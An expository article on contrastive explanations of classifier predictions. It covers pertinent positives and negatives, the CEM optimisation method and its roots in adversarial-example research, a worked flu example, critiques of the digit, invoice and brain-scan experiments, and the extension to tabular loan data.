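# Contrastive explanations: explaining a prediction by the features present and the features absent

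## What it means to explain a prediction by presence and absence

A contrastive explanation accounts for one prediction of a machine learning model in two ways at once, by features that the input has and by features that it lacks. Doctors reason like this. A patient with a cough, a fever and a cold may have flu or may have pneumonia, and if the same patient brings up no sputum and has no chills, flu becomes the likelier diagnosis. The missing symptoms matter there as well as the ones the patient came in with. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, use this case as their example. They set out to explain the outputs of neural networks in the same form: the input belongs to this class because these features are present and because those features are absent. (Authors disagree about the word "contrastive", and many keep it for the half about what would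 have changed the outcome.)

People want such explanations because the models are so large. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that a modern model may have an internal state of millions of interdependent values, and that a person may be unable to follow the whole route from input to decision. People affected by the decision still want to know whether they were treated fairly, or what they could do differently next time. Explaining one prediction is a much smaller task than explaining the whole model, and anyone who can run the model can check the explanation.

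### Fact and foil

Philosophers used the idea of a contrast before it was applied to classifiers. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Peter Lipton (1990) starts from the view that we explain a thing by giving its causes. But an event has many causes, and most of them explain nothing to the person who asks. Lipton's later paper *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India. A peasant may attribute it to the drought, while a World Health Organization official may blame the government for failing to stock food. Lipton argues that they are answering different questions. The drought explains why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, and the government's failure explains why it happened in India rather than in other countries.

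In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that brought the philosophy and psychology of explanation to computer scientists, Miller (2017) gives the general form of contrastive questions as "Why P rather than Q?". Following Lipton, he calls P, which happened, the fact and Q, which did not, the foil. Speakers often leave the foil out. For example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed", and then "because she was hot" is a good answer. If the speaker meant "rather than turn on the air conditioning", the same answer is useless, because being hot would also have been a reason to turn on the air conditioning.

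Researchers disagree about whether every explanation has a foil. Miller reports that most authors in his field think so, and that Van Bouwel and Weber think people sometimes ask only for a causal story. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes a similar disagreement about explanation in science, along with a third view that the dispute is only about language. This matters little for classifiers, because a classifier picks from a fixed list of answers, so at least one foil is always available. The person asking may still have a particular foil in mind and not mention it.

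A good answer cites a difference between fact and foil. In one of Lipton's cases, Smith contracted paresis, a late result of syphilis, and Jones did not. Smith's syphilis explains this if Jones never had the disease. If Jones also had syphilis, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis, but it doesn't explain why Smith rather than Jones fell ill. Miller gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. It labels one a spider rather than a beetle because the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The answer can leave out eyes and wings, which is one reason contrastive answers tend to be shorter than complete ones.

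Lipton thinks we would really like to compare Smith with Smith himself in a world where he stayed healthy. Since nobody can observe that world, we use Jones as a stand-in. With a classifier, we don't need a stand-in, because we can change the input and run the program again. But one difficulty Lipton raises still applies. Asking what would have been different if the outcome had been different means reasoning backwards, and such questions are vague. (If the match had not lit, would it have been damp, or would nobody have struck it?) Many different inputs would have led a classifier to the foil, and contrastive methods choose among them by looking for the smallest change of a permitted kind.

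### Classifiers, scores and attributions

A classifier is a function that takes a list of features, such as symptoms or pixels, and returns one class from a fixed list. It usually computes a prediction score for each class, which may be a probability or a raw number, and returns the class with the highest score. With only two classes, it can compare a single score with a threshold. A local explanation concerns one prediction for one input, while a global explanation describes the whole model. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a simplified model that is accurate around one case can mislead anyone who relies on it elsewhere.

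The commonest kind of local explanation is feature attribution, which gives each feature of the input a number for its contribution to the score. Three methods of this kind recur in the literature on contrastive explanation:

- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, blanks out random parts of the input, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the most weight on samples close to the original.
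- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, passes the score back through the network layer by layer, so that the shares of the input features add up to the score.
- Grad-CAM uses the gradients of a class's score inside an image network to draw a coarse heatmap of the regions that raised it.

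Different explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, ran five explanation methods on models of student performance and found that the methods systematically disagreed for the same students and models.

Some explanations are another input instead of a list of numbers. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input, produced by any kind of change, that the model classifies differently. A semifactual explanation is a changed input that the model classifies the same way, as in "even if this were different, the result would be the same".

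A contrastive explanation combines a pertinent positive and a pertinent negative. A pertinent positive is a smallest part of the input that gets the same prediction when everything else is set to "absent", so the search for it may only delete features. A pertinent negative is a smallest addition to the input that changes the prediction, so the search for it may only add features. That addition must stay absent for the original prediction to hold. The meaning of "absent" is clear enough for a symptom, but it needs a definition for an age or an income.

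Dhurandhar and colleagues illustrate explanation by presence and absence with a man called Steve, who is tall, has long hair and does not wear glasses. The description mentions glasses, and not the many other things Steve lacks, because Bob is also tall and long-haired but wears them. A pertinent negative likewise distinguishes an input from the closest class to which it does not belong. Dhurandhar and colleagues expect pertinent negatives to be most useful when two classes are similar, such as flu and pneumonia. For classes as different as microwaves and airplanes, the list of missing features could be long enough to overwhelm the reader. Lipton, quoted by Miller, sets a similar condition for sensible contrastive questions, which is that the fact and foil should have largely similar histories so that the differences stand out.

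### A worked example

Take an invented classifier for patients who have either flu or pneumonia. Each symptom counts as 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not, and the classifier computes

flu score = 3 × cough + 11 × fever + 8 × cold − 11 × sputum − 10 × chills − 10.

The output is flu if the score is above 0 and pneumonia otherwise. Our patient has a cough, a fever and a cold, so the score is 3 + 11 + 8 − 10 = 12 and the output is flu.

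It often makes sense to require the winning class to lead the next one by a minimum amount. Dhurandhar and colleagues use such a confidence margin, written κ. With a margin of 5 in this example, a set of symptoms counts as flu only if it scores at least 5, and as pneumonia only if it scores −5 or less. The table gives the score for every deletion from the patient's symptoms and every addition to them.

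| Symptoms given to the classifier | Score | Output | Clears a margin of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cough, fever, cold (the patient) | 12 | flu | yes |
| fever, cold | 9 | flu | yes |
| cough, fever | 4 | flu | no |
| cough, cold | 1 | flu | no |
| fever | 1 | flu | no |
| cold | −2 | pneumonia | no |
| cough | −7 | pneumonia | yes |
| no symptoms | −10 | pneumonia | yes |
| the patient's three, with chills | 2 | flu | no |
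| the patient's three, with sputum | 1 | flu | no |
| the patient's three, with sputum and chills | −9 | pneumonia | yes |

With the margin at 5, the pertinent positive is fever and cold, the smallest set of symptoms that clears the margin. No single symptom is enough, since fever alone scores only 1 and a cold or a cough alone falls on the pneumonia side. Among the pairs, fever with cold scores 9, cough with fever scores 4, and cough with cold scores 1. All three symptoms together also clear the margin, but that set is larger than necessary.

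Without the margin, fever alone is enough because it scores 1, and it becomes the pertinent positive because one symptom is fewer than two. Cough and cold together also score 1, and neither is enough by itself, so that pair contains nothing superfluous either. It isn't the pertinent positive only because "smallest" in this example means the fewest symptoms. The classifier and the patient are the same as before, and the explanation has changed because whoever ran the search chose a different margin.

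The pertinent negative is more stable, because it is the same with or without the margin of 5. The classifier uses two symptoms that the patient lacks, chills and sputum. Adding chills alone lowers the score from 12 to 2, and adding sputum alone lowers it to 1, so the output is still flu in both cases. Adding both lowers the score to −9, which changes the output to pneumonia and satisfies the margin, so the pair is the only pertinent negative. Removing fever and adding chills also gives a score of −9 and an output of pneumonia, but this is a counterfactual rather than a pertinent negative because one of the changes is a deletion.

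The search has produced two more patients to compare with the real one. The same-class patient has only fever and a cold and is still diagnosed with flu, so those two symptoms are enough for the diagnosis without the cough. The different-class patient has all five symptoms and is diagnosed with pneumonia. This case shows how close the foil is and what the doctor would have had to find for the output to be different.

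Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives are both easy to overread. Fever and cold suffice for flu only if everything else is absent. Adding sputum and chills lowers the patient's score from 9 to −12, so a pertinent positive does not guarantee the prediction. Dhurandhar and colleagues write that even the positives and negatives together are only "in some sense sufficient". For the negatives, the classifier would still predict flu if the patient had just one of sputum and chills, although "flu, because sputum and chills are absent" sounds as if both had to be absent.

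These explanations account for the classifier's output, not the patient's illness. If the weights are medically wrong, fever and cold are still the correct pertinent positive for this classifier, so a doctor who finds the explanation strange learns something about the weights.

### Evidence for and evidence against

Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish pertinent negatives from the negative scores in feature attributions, which are easy to confuse with them. They argue that someone who asks why an input belongs to a class wants the evidence in favour, and that a pertinent negative provides it, since the prediction holds partly because that feature is missing. A negatively relevant feature, one with a negative score, is by definition evidence against the prediction, which the model made despite that feature.

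A second patient has cough, fever, cold and sputum, and is narrowly diagnosed with flu, with a score of 1. Her sputum contributes −11, so it is negatively relevant. Without it, her score would be 12 and the diagnosis more secure. Her pertinent negative is chills, since adding them would lower her score from 1 to −9. The first patient had no sputum, and its absence helped keep the diagnosis in place. The same symptom can therefore be evidence against the prediction in one patient and half of a pertinent negative in another.

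In a weighted sum, the obvious contribution of a symptom is its weight times its value. For the first patient, that gives 3 for cough, 11 for fever and 8 for cold, and 0 for sputum and chills, because the patient has neither. *What is relevant in a text document?* interprets an input with no LRP relevance as uninvolved in the decision. For this simple case, Bach and colleagues also give each feature an equal share of the constant. The constant is −10 and there are five symptoms, so each figure drops by 2, to 1, 9, 6, −2 and −2, which add up to the score of 12. But now sputum and chills look like evidence against flu in a patient who has neither, even though their absence separates this patient from the one with pneumonia. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that requiring the contributions to add up to the score neither fixes a unique answer nor ensures a meaningful one.

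LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, has a different limitation. Its samples only switch off parts that are present in the input, so no sample of our patient has sputum, and the fitted sum cannot show how sputum would affect the prediction. An absent symptom can still appear in a LIME explanation. In the illustration near the start of their paper, a model predicts flu, with sneezing and headache counting towards the prediction and "no fatigue" counting against it. The lack of fatigue plays the opposite role to a pertinent negative, because it makes flu less likely.

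The example also suggests that the gap between the two kinds of explanation depends partly on how someone has coded the features. Suppose the designer of our classifier had used "no sputum" and "no chills" as features with the value 1 when the symptom is missing. The same classifier would then read

flu score = 3 × cough + 11 × fever + 8 × cold + 11 × no sputum + 10 × no chills − 31,

and every patient would get the same score as before. Weight times value would now credit the first patient's missing symptoms with 11 and 10 points in favour of flu. An attribution can therefore register a helpful absence, provided that someone thought beforehand to make a feature of it.

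One number per feature cannot so easily show which absences matter together. In a weighted sum, a reader can work this out by subtracting from 12, but a more complicated model has no such sum. Mittelstadt and colleagues adapt Miller's arthropod example, in which someone hears that an animal has six legs and four wings and takes it for a bee. They will accept that it is a spider only on learning both that it has eight legs and that it has no wings. One number per feature gives no good way to decide whether the belief should depend wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings, or weakly on both. A pertinent negative avoids this problem because it is defined as a set of absent features.

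## Handwritten digits, invoices and brain scans: the original Contrastive Explanations Method

With five symptoms, a reader can list every deletion and addition and pick the smallest one that works. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, too many to try every combination. Dhurandhar and colleagues instead treated the search as a numerical optimisation problem. In their Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM), a program starts from no change and adjusts all the pixels little by little in whichever direction lowers a penalty. They speak of explaining "black box" classifiers, but their program needs gradients, the rates at which the classifier's scores change as each input feature changes. It therefore suits neural networks, which supply gradients, but not every kind of model.

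### Two separate problems

Write x₀ for the input, t₀ for the class the network gave it, and δ for a list of numbers with one entry per feature. To find the pertinent negative, the program looks for the δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

c · f_neg(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

where, for the scores that the network gives to x₀ + δ,

f_neg(δ) = max { score of t₀ − highest score of any other class, −κ }.

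f_neg is a hinge loss. If the original class leads by 12 points, the loss is 12. It falls as the lead shrinks, drops below zero once another class is ahead, and stops falling at −κ, when the other class leads by the full confidence margin. After that, pushing the scores further apart doesn't lower the sum, and the program can only lower it by making the change smaller. The constant c sets the weight of the loss relative to the other terms in the sum.

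The two middle terms, β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², are together called an elastic net. ‖δ‖₁ adds up the absolute sizes of the changes and tends to make most of them exactly zero, which keeps the explanation to a few features. ‖δ‖₂² adds up the squares of the changes, so it penalizes large changes to single features most heavily.

AE stands for an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an input and then rebuild it. The one for MNIST compresses each image to 14 × 14 numbers. Because it was trained on digits, it rebuilds digits well and other images badly, so the difference between an image and its reconstruction roughly measures the image's distance from the data manifold, the set of inputs that look like real data. Dhurandhar and colleagues set γ to zero when they have no good autoencoder, which removes the term.

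The sum itself allows deletions, but the limits on the values of δ prevent them. For a digit, every entry of δ must be zero or positive, so a pixel may get brighter but never darker.

To find the pertinent positive, the program minimises a second sum:

c · f_pos(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

where, for the scores that the network gives to δ alone,

f_pos(δ) = max { highest score of any other class − score of t₀, −κ }.

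Here δ is what remains of the input after the deletions. It may contain only what x₀ already contains, and the elastic net now penalises whatever the program keeps. A NeurIPS reviewer of Dhurandhar and colleagues' paper asked how this division into present and missing parts applies to continuous values. The question is fair, because a grey pixel is partly present and could still get brighter.

The flu classifier from the previous section shows how the terms trade off. In this example, the patient has cough, fever and cold, the margin κ is 5, β is 0.1, and there is no autoencoder. Since a symptom is either 0 or 1, each added symptom increases the penalty by 0.1 + 1 = 1.1.

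| Added symptoms | Loss f_neg | Elastic net | Sum with c = 0.1 | Sum with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 0 | 1.2 | 12 |
| chills | 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| sputum | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| sputum and chills | −5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | −2.8 |

With c at 0.1, the first sum is lowest when the program adds nothing or adds sputum alone, and neither changes the diagnosis. With c at 1, it is clearly lowest when the program adds both symptoms. The right value of c depends on the classifier and the patient, so the program has to search for it. The second sum, again with c at 1, is lowest for fever and cold, at −5 + 2.2 = −2.8, the same pertinent positive as before.

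Although CEM returns the two answers as one explanation, it solves the two problems independently. They share no variable, and the program tests the pertinent negative on the complete input, never on the pertinent positive. In the flu case, sputum and chills are both necessary to overturn the diagnosis of the real patient. For the pared-down patient with only a fever and a cold, sputum alone would tip the score to −2 and chills alone would tip it to −1. The sentence "flu, because fever and cold are present and because sputum and chills are absent" therefore joins facts about two different patients. (Some later methods put both halves into a single objective.)

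The hinge loss also determines the explanation's foil. It compares t₀ with whichever other class scores highest, so the program moves towards the class that is easiest to reach. Someone who wants to know why a digit is a 3 rather than an 8 may instead get an explanation of why it is a 3 rather than a 5.

### How the program searches

Dhurandhar and colleagues minimise both sums with a projected version of FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. For the pertinent negative, δ starts at zero everywhere, and each iteration has four steps.

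1. The program computes the gradient of every part of the sum except β‖δ‖₁, and moves each entry of δ a small distance downhill.
2. It then moves each entry towards zero by β, and sets the entry to exactly zero if it was already within β of it. This shrinkage takes care of ‖δ‖₁, which has a kink at zero and so no gradient there.
3. It projects the result onto the permitted values. For a pertinent negative, any entry that has gone below zero returns to zero, and this is where the rule against deletions takes effect.
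4. It starts the next iteration from a point slightly further along, by adding k/(k + 3) of the latest move, where k is the number of the iteration. This momentum is nothing at first and approaches the whole of the latest move later on. The program projects this point too.

Dhurandhar and colleagues give the settings in a supplement. β is 0.1, and γ is 100 with an autoencoder and 0 without one. The step size starts at 0.01 and shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations. The program runs nine rounds of 1,000 iterations, each with a different value of the weight c, starting at 0.1. If the loss never reaches its target in a round, the next round uses ten times the weight. If it does, the program averages c with another value, which they do not specify. In an ordinary bisection search, it would be the largest weight that had failed so far.

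With these settings, the early rounds may produce nothing. An entry at zero becomes nonzero after the first shrinkage only if its step, 0.01 times its gradient, exceeds 0.1, so the gradient must be above 10. The squared term has no slope at zero, so without an autoencoder the whole gradient must come from c times the loss. At c = 0.1, brightening a pixel would have to reduce the original class's lead by more than 100 points per unit of brightness. After two failed rounds, c has risen to 10, and a reduction of just over 1 point per unit is enough.

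After all the rounds, the program returns the δ with the smallest elastic-net penalty among those that met the target for the loss. Dhurandhar and colleagues give the target as a loss of 0, which is the minimum of the hinge when κ is 0. For a positive margin κ, the minimum is −κ.

Nine rounds of 1,000 iterations come to 9,000 steps for each half of the explanation, or 18,000 for one image. The Alan Turing Institute's *Contrastive Explanation Method*, a short guide to the technique, lists the computation required as a limitation, along with results that can depend heavily on the settings. The two halves are also easy to confuse. The guide describes pertinent negatives as features that could be removed to change the prediction, such as late payments on a loan application, but in CEM a pertinent negative is something to add.

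### The debt to adversarial attacks

Most of these techniques come from research on attacking neural networks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) altered a photograph of an ostrich in three ways, and a well-known image classifier labelled the results "safe", "shoe shop" and "vacuum". Pin-Yu Chen was first author on that paper and is one of two lead authors on the CEM paper.

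For an attack that may end in any wrong class, Chen and colleagues use the same hinge loss as f_neg, margin included, together with the same elastic net. Their algorithm has the same shrinkage and momentum steps, and also picks its result from the successful iterations by the size of the change. Even κ is the same number with another purpose, because an attacker raises it to make an adversarial example more likely to fool other networks as well. The search for a pertinent negative is this attack with an autoencoder term and a ban on deletions. (The earlier paper also clears up a detail. It includes c in the function whose gradient the program follows, while Dhurandhar and colleagues omit it from their printed version, presumably by a slip, since varying c would otherwise have no effect.)

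CEM's origin in adversarial attacks raises an objection. If a faint speckle makes the network read a 3 as a 5, then "it is a 3 because this speckle is absent" may be true of the network, but it teaches a reader nothing about threes and fives. Dhurandhar and colleagues reply that attacks add and delete freely, whereas CEM permits only additions when it searches for a pertinent negative and only deletions when it searches for a pertinent positive. They also point out that the search for a pertinent positive, unlike an attack, looks for a part of the input that keeps the class.

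The ban on deletions rules out some adversarial changes, but it still allows additions such as scattered, slightly brighter pixels. The search for positives has a different goal, but that does not answer the objection to the negatives. The autoencoder term answers it better, because it penalises images that do not look like digits. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, also point to plausibility as the way to tell an explanation by changed inputs from an adversarial example. But Dhurandhar and colleagues used an autoencoder only for the digits. That matters little for their invoices, where each feature is a named event and any addition means something. The objection still applies to the brain scans, which consist of thousands of continuous measurements.

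### Digits

The digit classifier was a convolutional network, the usual design for images, with two groups of convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Dhurandhar and colleagues trained it on 60,000 images, and it labelled about 99.4% of the test images correctly.

In the paper's opening example, the network classifies an image as a 3. The pertinent positive is a set of bright pixels that still looks like a 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that, if added, would turn the digit into a 5. In other examples, a horizontal line turns a 4 into a 9, additions turn a 7 into a 9, and a loop turns a 1 into a 6. A person with a pen might make these same changes, and they show which digit each original is most easily confused with.

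LIME and LRP gave no such lines for the same images. LRP assigned no relevance to most pixels, including the black background where the missing strokes would go, but gave slightly negative relevance to a small curve at the upper left of the 4. LIME divides an image into patches and scores each patch, so it marked most of each digit as relevant. Dhurandhar and colleagues conclude that neither method shows what is necessary and sufficient for the prediction. Their own pertinent positives don't fully show this either. A pertinent positive is sufficient when everything else is black, but its pixels may not be strictly necessary, because a different set might also have sufficed.

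The autoencoder made the explanations bolder. A small part of the tail was enough to explain a 2 without it, but with it the explanation had a much thicker tail and more of the vertical curve. The line that turns the 4 into a 9 also became more pronounced, and when a 0 became an 8, the autoencoder added pixels to the lower loop so that the two holes had similar sizes. Dhurandhar and colleagues regard this as a clear improvement. It probably is for the negatives, which look less like speckle as a result.

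According to Dhurandhar and colleagues, the pertinent positive found with the autoencoder contains all the highlighted pixels of the one found without it, at the same level of confidence. The smaller set was therefore already sufficient, and the extra pixels serve to make the digit recognisable. A reader who takes the thick 2 as the minimum will overestimate the pixels required for the classification. The scrap of tail found without the autoencoder is less pleasant to look at but closer to the definition of a pertinent positive.

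All these judgements come from looking at pictures. One reviewer of Dhurandhar and colleagues' paper called the statements about visual quality subjective and wanted them tested with several people. The reviewer also found the positives much harder to interpret than the negatives, and noted that the method does not require the pixels it keeps to form a meaningful part of the image.

Artelt and Hammer observe that the method can also return an empty pertinent positive, because an input with every feature switched off may already get the same class as the original. A digit classifier must give some label to an all-black image, so this can happen for one of the ten digits unless the margin κ rules it out. Artelt and Hammer suggest giving only the pertinent negative in such cases, or requiring some features to stay switched on.

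MNIST is also unusually convenient for this kind of method because a black pixel means there is no ink. In a later paper from largely the same team, *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019) concede that brightening pixels may not give interpretable additions even in greyscale images. The altered image may look realistic as a whole while the added part means nothing on its own. For colour photographs, Dhurandhar and colleagues had proposed treating the most common pixel value as "no signal". Luss and colleagues reject this kind of definition because the background may be any colour, and an "addition" that moves an object's pixels towards the background colour would make the object vanish.

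### Invoices

The second experiment used millions of invoices that a large corporation received in one year from tens of thousands of vendors in 150 countries. A team that approves invoices had labelled each as low, medium or high risk. The features were events that hint at the level of risk, such as a vendor's appearance on a government list of forbidden parties. A network with three fully connected layers predicted the team's label with 91.6% accuracy in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest.

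One published example is an invoice that the network rated medium risk. Three events had occurred: the vendor was registered with the company, the goods were on a list of commodities that fraudsters find easy to manipulate, and the vendor was in a high-risk country. The pertinent positive is the registration and the risky commodity. These two alone are enough for a medium rating, so the explanation omits the country. The pertinent negative is an entry on the forbidden-parties list, which would have raised the rating to high. An expert agreed that registration kept the risk manageable despite the risky commodity, and added that an invoice from a forbidden party would certainly have been blocked.

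A medium rating lies between low and high, and Dhurandhar and colleagues take the result to mean that this invoice was closer to high risk than to low. That holds only for additions. Changing a single event by making the goods ordinary ones might have lowered the rating to low, but CEM does not consider that change because it is a deletion. Additions can also make an invoice look safer. For an invoice rated as high risk, the pertinent negative was a pair of reassuring events, registration with the company and a number from Dun & Bradstreet, a firm that identifies businesses. The explanation for the high rating therefore includes the absence of both.

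For a wider test, Dhurandhar and colleagues drew 15 invoices at random from each of the three predicted classes and asked experts whether the highlighted features were suitable to produce the classification. The experts accepted 90.3% of CEM's pertinent positives and 94.7% of its pertinent negatives. For comparison, the researchers used the features that LIME and LRP scored positively, and the experts accepted 86.6% of LIME's and 88.2% of LRP's. The researchers found no good equivalent of pertinent negatives in either method, so they had no comparison for the 94.7%.

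These differences are tiny. With 45 invoices, the 2.1 points between CEM and LRP correspond to about one invoice, and the 3.7 points between CEM and LIME to fewer than two. The percentages also do not correspond to whole invoices, since 90.3% of 45 is 40.6 and 94.7% is 42.6. Dhurandhar and colleagues may have averaged over several experts, but they do not say how many experts there were or explain the calculation. One reviewer doubted that the differences were statistically significant, observed that the experts seemed to like everything the algorithm produced, and questioned whether people are good at judging this kind of risk.

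It is also unclear what the experts' approval measures. Almost any expert would agree that a place on the forbidden-parties list makes an invoice riskier, so a random choice from the absent warning signs might have done well too. The experiment included no such control. The network's accuracy also implies that it misjudges about one invoice in twelve, and a faithful explanation of a misjudged invoice ought to look odd to an expert because it exposes bad reasoning. High approval is therefore evidence in favour of the network and the explanations taken together, and it cannot separate the two.

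### Brain scans

The third experiment used ABIDE I, a public collection of brain scans of people with and without a diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder. Dhurandhar and colleagues used scans of 147 autistic and 146 neurotypical people, all right-handed males with an average age of 16.5. Each scan recorded brain activity at rest. The researchers divided the brain into 200 regions and computed the correlation in activity between each of the 19,900 pairs of regions. They kept only the positive correlations.

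A single-layer network trained on these connections correctly classified about 61% of the people left out of training. Guessing would get about half right, since the group was about evenly divided. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe the network's accuracy as equal to the best published results as of 2018.

They then chose ten people at random, five whom the model had classified as autistic and five as typical, and grouped the connections in each explanation by brain network. In four of the five classified as autistic, the pertinent positives mostly involved the visual network. The pertinent negatives in all five mostly involved the default mode network, a set of regions active at rest. The pattern was reversed in the people classified as typical, with positives in the default mode network and negatives in the visual network. LRP also highlighted the default mode network in all five typical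 cases, but found positive relevance in the visual network in only two of the five autistic cases.

Dhurandhar and colleagues see this as agreeing with earlier findings that autistic people have weaker connections in the default mode network and stronger ones in the visual network. They also claim that CEM identifies the relevant connections more reliably than LRP, and that its explanations could help to reduce diagnostic errors. The comparison with LRP is based on only five people, with CEM succeeding for four of them and LRP for two. They did not test the claim about diagnosis. A reviewer also complained that the paper hardly described how the domain experts took part in the evaluation.

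The reversal between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two patterns mirror each other largely as a result of coming from the same set of weights. A single-layer network computes weighted sums, as the flu classifier does, so a connection that counts towards "typical" in one person counts towards "typical" in everyone. Such a connection is a candidate for the pertinent positive if it is strong in a person classified as typical, and for the pertinent negative if it is weak in a person classified as autistic, because strengthening it would move the score towards "typical". Since all the explanations depend on the same weights, ten that agree are closer to a single observation about the network than to ten separate observations about people.

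That network misclassified nearly two people in five. If the ten were representative, it mislabeled about four of them, and CEM would have explained those labels in the same way as the correct ones. The explanations may correctly describe what a weak classifier relied on, but they give little reason to believe that the same connections distinguish autistic people from others.

### The figure of 100%

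Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested the explanations from all three datasets by feeding them back into the classifiers. The classifiers gave every pertinent positive the same class as its original input, and adding each pertinent negative to its original input changed the class. They report that the explanations were "100% effective" and conclude that people can trust the method to give highly informative explanations.

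The program's selection rule guarantees this result. It keeps only versions of δ whose loss met the target, which for a pertinent negative happens only when another class scores at least as high as the original one. Feeding the answer back therefore repeats a check the answer has already passed. A reviewer made much the same point, writing that "some deterministic behavior is expected" in such a test, but still wanted measurements of how well the features served as explanations.

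The figure shows only that the search always found an explanation, which it might not have done with an unsuitable c or too few iterations. It doesn't show whether the explanations were as small as possible. For a neural network this isn't guaranteed, because gradient descent may stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest. Artelt and Hammer note the lack of theoretical guarantees and add that the explanations may be very sensitive to the choice of penalties. Dhurandhar and colleagues could have tested this sensitivity by varying β, κ and γ and counting how often the highlighted features changed. One of their reviewers asked for a discussion of such choices, but the supplement only lists the settings.

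### Do networks use absent features?

CEM assumes that missing features matter to a classifier and that standard attribution methods overlook them. The digit pictures are examples of this, but they don't show how common it is. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied the question by looking inside image networks.

They say that a neuron, one of the small units that make up a network, encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. A network can do this with a negative connection from a detector for the concept and another source that keeps the neuron active when the concept is absent. For example, a neuron for Irish setters may respond to a setter's snout and become less active when a spaniel's snout appears.

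To see whether trained networks contain such neurons, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated each neuron in a late layer most strongly and pasted a small patch into a random corner. Some patches came from the images that activated the neuron least. Others were random and served as a control, because any pasted square makes an image slightly unnatural and might lower the activation for that reason alone. In VGG19, an older image network, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random one and 0.94 with a least-activating one. In ResNet-50 the figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer, a newer design, where the activation fell from −0.14 to −0.18 with a random patch and to −0.24 with a least-activating one.

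Hesse and colleagues often found that the concepts suppressing a neuron came from classes closely related to the one the neuron helped recognise. For instance, neurons that mattered for recognising Border collies became less active when parts of a Leonberger, another dog breed, appeared. This fits Dhurandhar and colleagues' expectation that absences help most when classes are similar, although Hesse and colleagues based their finding on inspecting examples, not on a count.

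They also confirm that attribution in its usual form misses these absences. In one test they trained a small network to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. For images without one, the attribution method highlighted pixels of other colours and did not show that the lack of green was decisive. Their remedy is to compute the attribution for a class on images from other classes, where the missing concept is present and gets a negative score. Similarly, in the flu example, sputum scored −11 only for the patient who had it. Attribution can therefore reveal absences without pertinent negatives, if someone applies it to the right inputs.

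This work does not vindicate CEM's explanations of images either. Hesse and colleagues criticise the 2018 experiments for equating absence with black pixels, because black may be part of an object in a natural photograph. A network that reacts to a blacked-out region may be responding to the black rather than to the lack of what was there before.

Their last experiment shows how overlooking the absence of a feature can leave a network biased. They created a set of skin-lesion images in which every benign lesion appeared with a colourful patch and no malignant one did. A network trained on these images learned to rely on the patch. They then used an established remedy, which penalises the network during training for treating the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. Accuracy on images without patches rose from 51% to 77%. But when they put patches on the malignant lesions instead, the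 network recognised only 17% of those, because it still treated the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising the network for this as well brought accuracy on images without patches to 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data, but the network still recognised only 43% of the malignant lesions with patches.

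## Loan applications: deciding what counts as absent

Zero could stand for absence in the digits and the invoices, but it rarely can in a table of loan applications. An income of zero is a real value that counts against the applicant, and a debt of zero counts in the applicant's favor. No applicant has an age of zero. The purpose of the loan is a category, such as a car or furniture, so a zero in that column would only be an arbitrary code for one of the categories.

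Zero doesn't work even for entries that really are missing. One applicant in the credit tutorial of AIX360, IBM's toolkit for explaining machine learning models, has never paid late, so they have no entry for the number of months since their last late payment. A zero there would make them appear to have paid late this month, which is about the riskiest value the column can hold.

*Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) adapted contrastive explanations to tables of this kind. Its Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations Method (MACEM) needs only the class probabilities that the classifier returns for each input. It can therefore explain decision trees and random forests, which combine the outputs of many trees. Both are common in banking, and neither supplies gradients. According to the paper, experts in finance, healthcare and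 other industries had asked for explanations of models that they could only query. They were giving up methods like LIME because explanations that rely on a simpler substitute model did not meet their regulatory standards.

### Base values

MACEM gives every feature a base value, the value that carries no signal or is the least interesting. Ideally the user supplies these values, along with the range each feature may take. Otherwise the program uses the median for numeric features and the most frequent value for categorical ones.

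*Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Models* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, gives the fuller reasons. A few extreme incomes hardly affect the median but can pull the mean a long way. If a column is mostly zeros, its median is zero, so the old definition of absence still applies where it made sense. For categories, the argument is that rare values catch a reader's attention. Most people in a set of health records don't have cancer, so a record of cancer stands out and "no cancer" is the natural base value.

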